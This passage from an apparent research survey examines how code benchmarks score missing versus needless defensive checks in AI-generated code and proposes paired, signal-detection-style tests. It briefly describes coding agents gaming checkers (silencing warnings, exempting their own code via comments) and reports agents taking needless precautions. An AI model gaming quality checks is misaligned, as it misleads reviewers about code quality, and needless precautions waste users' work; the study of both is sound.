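    results.extend(matches)
```

The `continue` statement skips to the next file. The first test saves the program from opening a file that no rule applies to, and from any error in reading it. The second test looks almost identical but is redundant, because adding an empty list to the results changes nothing. Orlanski and colleagues criticize the empty-list checks without distinguishing between the two.

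SlopCodeBench's released checker, *scb-check*, offers a partial remedy. A programmer can put a comment inside a function to mark it as a trust boundary, meaning that it deliberately validates data from outside, and the checker then hides the pattern matches in that function. This works only if the comment is accurate, and an agent that knew about the option could use it to exempt its own code.

Across all models, agents' code had an average verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.19 for 473 open-source Python projects. The comparison is rough, because the agents wrote new programs from short specifications while the projects had been through years of maintenance. Verbosity increased during a problem in 75.5% of runs, but almost all of the increase came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while pattern matches per line grew by only 0.3%. Agents' code may well have had too many guards from the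 start, but the benchmark results are not evidence that guards became denser with each edit.

The benchmark also separately tests how programs respond to failures. The pass rate on these tests fell from 80.1% at the start of a problem to 62.2% at the end. Later stages are harder, so the decline doesn't prove that the agents' error handling got worse. Still, the results show that code with many wasteful patterns can handle errors badly. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that failures usually came from bad error handlers rather than missing ones.

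Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for cleaner code and warned against several habits, including "extra defensive checks or try/catch blocks that are abnormal". Verbosity fell by 27.5% to 35.6% in the three OpenAI models they compared in detail. The number of stages at which GPT-5.5 passed every test also fell, from 29 to 18, while the number for GPT-5.3 Codex did not fall. The agents may have dropped some checks that the programs needed, but the same prompt also discouraged comments, helper functions and deep nesting, so we can't tell which instruction caused GPT-5.5 to pass fewer stages.

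A model that added a null test to every function would tend to score better on AUMOVIO's checkers but could score worse on SlopCodeBench. Neither score would show whether the tested value could ever be null.

### Code written to satisfy a checker

A model that receives a checker's output can change its code until the warnings stop. *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) made this a benchmark task. Its 1,794 tasks are of four types: fixing bugs, writing tests, responding to code review and fixing style problems. None is about error handling. The style tasks come closest, because some of their warnings concern unsafe code, such as storing the result of a function that returns null.

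Each style task gives the agent about nine warnings from a standard checker. After the agent has edited the code, its score is

(warnings resolved − new warnings) / original warnings,

with a minimum of zero, and it also scores zero if any of the project's tests fail. If an agent clears seven of nine warnings but adds so many guards that one function breaks the complexity rule, it scores (7 − 1) / 9, or 0.67. A needless check that triggers no warning costs nothing. The formula also can't distinguish an agent that fixed the cause of a warning from one that found a way to silence it. The best scores were 61.2% in Python, 35.6% in C++ and 27.3% in Java.

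*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve generated code, then tests ten techniques on four models with equal computing budgets. It covers readability, efficiency and security but leaves out reliability, where error handling would most naturally belong, on the grounds that small benchmark tasks can rarely measure it. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality besides the one their technique was meant to improve.

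One of the ten techniques is a loop in which the model revises its code in response to a static checker. It reduced warnings more than generating several programs and choosing the best, but an LLM judge rated its code lower for every model. The loop also lowered the pass rate by as much as 9.94 points on a set of short Python problems, but not on newer problems that the models could not have seen in training. Asking for better code, without the revision loop, increased warnings.

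Kadam concludes that models learn to game a single automatic measure of quality, and cites fixes that satisfied a checker but not human reviewers. Zinovyeva and colleagues suspected the same of guards in generated C. Kadam's results don't show specifically that the loop added needless checks, and LLM judges have biases too. Still, a model trained to reduce AUMOVIO's violation counts would probably write more null tests, whether or not they made the cars safer.

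The table compares the methods. A "needless check" here is one that does not change the program's results on valid data.

| Method | Effect of a needless check | Effect of a missing check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, as in SWE-bench | None | Lowers the score if a test creates the failure | Most failures never occur in the tests |
| Patterns that require guards, as at AUMOVIO | Often raises the score | Lowers the score, even if a caller guarantees the condition | Ignores the rest of the program |
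| Patterns that penalize guards, as in SlopCodeBench's verbosity | Lowers the score if it matches a rule | None | Can't tell a useful guard from a redundant one of the same form |
| Count of style warnings, as in OmniCode | None, unless it triggers a warning | Lowers the score only if it was among the warnings to fix | Rewards silencing a warning as much as fixing its cause |
| Maintainers' review, as in METR's study | May lead to rejection for poor quality | May lead to rejection for not solving the problem | Expensive and noisy, with no separate record of error handling |
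| Maintainers' criteria, as in FrontierCode | May cost a few points, or all of them if it breaks a blocking size limit | Can reduce the score to zero | Usually favors adding a check when in doubt, and the criteria are private |

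## How a test could reward the right amount of caution

A test that rewards the right amount of caution has to count missing checks and needless checks separately, in programs where the graders already know which checks belong. Researchers have built most of the parts for such a test, but nobody has yet combined them into one for generated code.

### Hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar, where an operator has to decide whether a faint blip is an aircraft or noise. An operator who reports every blip never misses an aircraft, so judging an operator's skill requires both the share of aircraft reported and the share of noise blips reported as aircraft.

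The same reasoning works for defensive checks. Call every place where a programmer could put a check a site. The hit rate *H* is the share of sites needing a check where the model adds one. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of all other sites where it adds one anyway. Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of site equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (*H* + 1 − *F*) / 2.

Suppose a test has 100 sites of each kind.

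| Model | Needed checks written | Needless checks written | Score on missing checks alone | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always checks | 100 | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| Never checks | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Selective | 85 | 15 | 85% | 85% |

A benchmark that counted only missing checks would rank the first model above the third, even though the first treats all sites the same. With 100 sites of each kind, the selective model's 85% has a margin of error of about five points, so distinguishing similar models requires more sites.

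A second measure, sensitivity or *d*′, separates a model's ability to tell the sites apart from its general willingness to add checks:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the selective model, *z*(0.85) is 1.04 and *z*(0.15) is −1.04, so *d*′ is about 2.07. A model that adds checks equally often at both kinds of site has a *d*′ of zero. (At exactly 0% or 100% *z* is infinite, so researchers adjust the counts slightly first.)

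A more cautious model with 96% hits and 37% false alarms also has a *d*′ of about 2.07, but its balanced accuracy is only 79%. Telling it to write fewer checks might be enough to fix this. The same instruction wouldn't help a model with a *d*′ of zero, because that model would drop needed and needless checks at the same rate.

In real code, sites that need no check probably far outnumber those that do. Li and colleagues found try-catch blocks in only about 3% of the developer-written Java functions they studied. If 30 functions out of 1,000 need a handler, the selective model, which is right 85% of the time at both kinds of site, writes about 26 needed handlers and 146 needless ones. A developer reading its code could fairly complain that most of the handlers are useless.

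A hit should also require a sensible response, so the test has to make the query in `get_price` fail and look at what the checkout page receives.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Balanced accuracy treats both mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. Let *M* be the cost of a missing check, *N* the cost of a needless one, and *r* the model's estimate of the probability that a site needs a check. By the same logic as the cost rule for a single check, the model should add it when

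*rM* > (1 − *r*)*N*, or *r* > *N* / (*M* + *N*).

If a missing check and an unnecessary one are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missing check is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. The selective model would then do best with 98% hits and 53% false alarms, under the usual assumption behind *d*′ that the evidence at the two kinds of site follows bell curves of equal width.

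| Behavior at 100 sites of each kind | Needed checks written | Needless checks written | Total cost if each mistake costs 1 | Total cost if a missing check costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective, 50% threshold | 85 | 15 | 30 | 165 |
| Selective, 9% threshold | 98 | 53 | 55 | 73 |
| Always checks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the last column, the model that always checks beats the selective model with the 50% threshold. A company that processes payments could reasonably prefer the model that always checks to one with much higher balanced accuracy. In a prototype, needless checks can be more harmful than missing ones, because a needless fallback may hide the bug the developer is looking for. If needless checks are ten times as harmful as missing ones, the selective model should be set to a hit rate of about 47% to keep its false alarm rate below 2%. A benchmark should therefore publish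 both rates, so that users can weight the two errors themselves.

### The same function in two settings

A test can check whether a model adapts by giving it the same function twice and changing only the setting. For example, `get_price` could receive its item number from the catalogue in one version and from a web address typed by a visitor in the other, and the model should validate the number only in the second version. Another pair could put the function in a prototype that its developer will delete tomorrow and in a system that charges customers' cards. The prototype can crash when a query fails, but the payment system should retry or refuse the sale.

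The grader counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both versions right. A model that always checks or never checks scores zero, and one that tosses a coin scores 25%. The selective model would score about 72% (0.85 × 0.85) if its mistakes in the two versions were independent. The function is the same in both versions, so its length, its difficulty and the model's familiarity with it can't explain a difference in behavior.

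XSTest, a test that Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, did something similar for chatbots that refuse harmless requests. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A chatbot that refuses everything handles all the unsafe prompts correctly but fails all the safe ones.

*ParanoiaEval*, by Luo and colleagues, is the closest existing test for coding agents. To find realistic situations, they searched 18,922 coding sessions for precautions that the available evidence had already made unnecessary. They then built 200 pairs of tasks in 50 open-source projects. One task in each pair contains a fact that makes some precaution unnecessary, and the other removes or reverses that fact. The fact always describes the world and is never an instruction such as "do not add checks".

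In one pair, the agent has to replace old code with `int.bit_count()`, which was added in Python 3.10. In the first version, the project supports nothing older than Python 3.10, so a fallback is useless. In the second, according to a note in the file, another tool copies this code and still uses Python 3.8.

Across eight models, agents took a precaution in 11.2% to 58.7% of the runs that contained a fact that made it unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate and Claude Opus 5 the highest. These precautions include repeated test runs, backups and requests for confirmation, so the range doesn't measure how often agents write needless checks. The 50 pairs in which the project itself rules out the failure are more relevant, because many of them concern null tests, type checks and fallbacks. In these pairs, agents took the precaution in 30.2% of runs when the failure was impossible and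 39.2% when it was possible. Treating these as a false-alarm rate and a hit rate gives a *d*′ of about 0.24, which means agents barely distinguished the two cases. This calculation is rough because removing the fact that rules out the failure makes a precaution reasonable but not always necessary.

The agents responded much better when the ruling fact was in the user's request. In the two groups of tasks where it was, it reduced precautions by about two-thirds, compared with about a fifth in the group just described. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the fact's location may explain part of the difference. An agent could fail because it never read the relevant file or because it read the file and added the check anyway, so a good test should record which files the agent opened.

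Of the runs with an unnecessary precaution, 92.7% still passed the functional tests. But when twenty experienced developers rated a sample of passing runs, they were less willing to accept those with needless precautions. Where the project ruled out the failure, they would have accepted 45% of the results with a needless precaution unchanged, compared with 78% of those without one. The developers saw each run alongside the fact that settled whether a precaution was needed, which probably made the precautions look worse than they would in an ordinary review.

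*ParanoiaEval* does not count a missing check as a mistake. In both versions of the `bit_count` pair, the reference solution is the same two-line change and passes the same tests, even though the new code would crash in the tool that uses Python 3.8. An agent that never takes any precaution would therefore have a perfect violation rate of 0%. Sonnet 4.6's rate is low mainly because it takes few precautions in either version.

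A second score, evidence responsiveness, corrects for this in part. If *V*₊ is the rate of precautions when the fact rules them out and *V*₋ is the rate when it doesn't,

responsiveness = 1 − *V*₊ / *V*₋.

For Opus 5 this is 1 − 58.7/78.7, or about 25%. An agent that takes every precaution scores zero, but the formula becomes 0/0 for an agent that takes none. Adding tests that fail when the agent leaves out a necessary precaution would cover that case. For the `bit_count` pair, the benchmark could run the copied code on Python 3.8.

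### Benchmarks of contracts and exceptions

Most tests of generated code never try invalid input, sometimes on purpose. *HumanEval* is a set of 164 short Python exercises, and *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) raised its average number of tests per exercise from about 10 to 764. It also wrote each function's preconditions as assertions, which raise an exception if a condition is false, and used them to filter out invalid inputs. This is fair to programs whose callers pass only valid input, but the tests can't show which programs would reject bad data.

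In *ContractEval*, Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) restored the invalid inputs for 364 such exercises. They translated the assertions into logic and used a solver to find inputs that break chosen assertions while satisfying the rest. They kept an input only if the reference program ran normally on it without the assertions and failed with them, so that an accidental crash would not be counted as a check. Five open models of around 12 to 15 billion parameters then wrote the functions. The table shows the averages.

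| Prompt | Programs that pass the tests on valid input | Invalid inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 77.7% | 0% |
| Task with its preconditions stated | 72.2% | 30.6% |
| Preconditions and examples of invalid input | 71.3% | 50.9% |

The 0% is weak evidence of carelessness, because a model told nothing about invalid input can reasonably write code that assumes callers won't supply any. Even the second row is open to interpretation, because Meyer would have objected to testing a stated precondition again inside the function. Lim and colleagues also define rejection in one place as raising Python's `AssertionError` and in another as that or some other explicit rejection, so it is unclear how they would score a function that raised a `ValueError`.

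The examples of invalid input showed the models what the graders wanted. One exercise requires its first input to be a non-empty string. Given only the description, a model checked the length but not the type. After seeing a call with the number 2.0 marked as invalid, it checked both.

*ContractEval* measures whether code is missing checks, and its ordinary tests can catch a check that rejects valid data. Over-strict checks may explain some of the drop in the pass rate, but so may other mistakes in the longer programs. Redundant checks don't lower the score in *ContractEval* or in CWEval's security tasks.

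In *CATCHALL*, a study of exception handling, Tao, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 120,000 try-catch blocks from 3,200 Android projects. In 100 cases from four of the projects, they could insert a model's handler into the real program and run tests that trigger the exception. GPT-4o passed in 13% of cases when it saw only the code to protect, and in 29% when it was also given information about the calling code, the exceptions that library functions tend to raise, and similar handlers from other projects.

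Every site in this benchmark comes from an existing handler, so the model never has to decide whether to write one. The design also favors the developers' way of recovering. One older method mostly caught exceptions and re-raised them, and it passed in only 9% of cases, although passing an exception on is often right. Tao and colleagues could add sites where the developers let exceptions through, but they would need more than a missing handler to show that a site doesn't need one.

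*ThrowBench* (2025) tests whether a model can predict which exception, if any, a program will raise on a given input, a skill that comes before writing a handler. The best model, Qwen2.5 Coder, scored 38% on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false predictions. Newer models may do much better than this early 2025 result.

The two-sided scores closest to hits and false alarms are for formal specifications, which state a function's preconditions and postconditions precisely enough for a program called a verifier to check them. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) measures both the share of valid inputs that a precondition admits and the share of invalid inputs that it rejects. In one example, a function swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote a precondition that excludes `+`, even though the function handles it correctly. The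 verifier accepted the specification, but the mistake lowers the first score. An empty precondition, which admits every input, does perfectly on the first score and badly on the second.

*Spec-Harness* treats an input as invalid if the reference program fails on it, which works for programs that fail fast. But if the reference program were our `get_price`, which returns 0 after a failed query, the failure would look like a normal result. *VerusEval* (2026), a similar benchmark, also records whether a contract rejects an invalid input or the program merely stops on it.

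None of these benchmarks scores generated code for both missing and redundant checks. *ParanoiaEval* has the paired settings and a score for needless work, *ContractEval* has the invalid inputs, and *CATCHALL* runs the handlers. *Spec-Harness* scores both errors, but only in specifications, where repeating a condition does no harm.

### How to establish that a check is needed

A combined test would need a reliable answer for every site, and each way of getting one has gaps.

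Types and callers are the strongest evidence of whether a check is needed. If a language's type system excludes null values, a null test is redundant. An analyzer can follow every call to `get_price` and confirm that each caller took the item number from the catalogue. This works for functions that only the project uses, but a public library has callers that no analyzer can see. Python's type annotations also don't stop a running program from passing the wrong type, and a new caller can break a guarantee that held when the graders labeled the site.

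Written preconditions cover some of the cases that code analysis can't, but they may be incomplete or wrong. Lim and colleagues had a model compare the assertions for 542 exercises with the task descriptions, and it judged that 12% did not match. Models could write missing preconditions, though some might be wrong. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) reports that, on short exercises, 66.7% to 81.1% of the contracts that models wrote from plain descriptions were sound on the first attempt. When the prompt asked only for postconditions, 11.5% to 13.0% were sound, because a guarantee about the result often holds only for valid input.

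Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose, for example by making the database refuse connections, and comparing how the program behaves with and without the code that handles the failure. It is the best way to find out whether that code helps, but it can't show that the failure would ever happen in normal use. If the catalogue can't store an item without a price, and a tester forces a missing price into the program anyway, a redundant check will look essential.

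The choice of fault matters too. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compared faults written by a language model with faults from fixed rules in the cloud software OpenStack. It warns that the model's faults are not automatically realistic or repeatable. The program also has to reach the altered code during the test. A fault that stops a service from starting reveals little about swallowed exceptions, so testers need small faults that let the program continue with bad data.

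Tests can require code to let one exception through and use a fallback for another. *ParanoiaEval* gives an example from Dynaconf, a Python library that loads programs' settings. Its loader treated every import error as a missing module and tried another way of loading the file, which hid errors inside the settings file. The tests for the repair require a missing module to trigger the fallback and an import error from inside the file to reach the caller, so code that catches everything or nothing fails. Graders need to know what the program should do, but they don't have to approve any particular pattern. *SpecGuardBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write checks for other code, states the general rule that an exception is a violation only if the specification makes it one. A test of this kind would be arbitrary if the specification didn't cover the exceptions being tested.

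Removing a check and rerunning the tests, as Goel and colleagues did with whole blocks, is only as reliable as the tests. Having agents write more tests may not help much. In one task from *SWE Atlas* (2026), the benchmark replaced a function that processes incoming mail with the single line `return 0`. GPT-5.4's test still passed because it used messages the program had already seen, for which 0 is the right answer. More generally, *SWE Atlas* found that agents test what code should do but rarely what it should not do.

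Maintainers can settle some of the remaining cases, but METR's blind review showed that they also disagree about good code. People seem to agree more when the questions are narrower and include the relevant facts. The developers who rated *ParanoiaEval* runs had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

A benchmark could label a site only when code analysis proves the answer or two independent methods agree. Misu and colleagues do something similar by leaving out any case that the verifier can't decide. But a benchmark built this way would omit the disputed sites, so it would be easier than real programming.

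### Objections to such a test

Penalizing models by a simple count of their try-catch blocks could teach them to leave out handlers that programs need. The selective model would improve its score by deleting all 100 of its checks, 85 of which are necessary. The same deletion would lower its balanced accuracy from 85% to 50%.

A model trained on paired tasks could learn to respond to an obvious phrase, such as "already validated", without learning to trace where a value comes from. Agents in *ParanoiaEval* responded better to facts in the request, which suggests that this shortcut would be easy to learn. Some pairs should therefore differ only in the calling code, and others should include an "already validated" comment where no validation takes place.

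A more basic objection is that maintainers of different projects want different checks. Lu and colleagues dealt with this in FrontierCode by letting each project's maintainers define what they would merge. A paired test could place the same function in two projects, one whose guidelines call for validation only at trust boundaries and one that validates every public function. This handles written preferences, but if a preference appears in neither the guidelines nor the existing code, an agent can't discover it, and the benchmark shouldn't score it.

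Safety-critical software can require checks that would be redundant elsewhere. Gerard Holzmann's ten rules for such code, written at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 2006, require each function to check the validity of its parameters. On a spacecraft, radiation can change a value in memory after the caller has tested it, and one bad value could end the mission. But the need for local checks varies even among safety-related programs. AUMOVIO's engineers often left out null tests in car software when a caller had already made them. A benchmark can account for this by including the applicable standard in the project's files. A second check on a value would then count as a false alarm in the online shop's code and as a hit in the spacecraft's.
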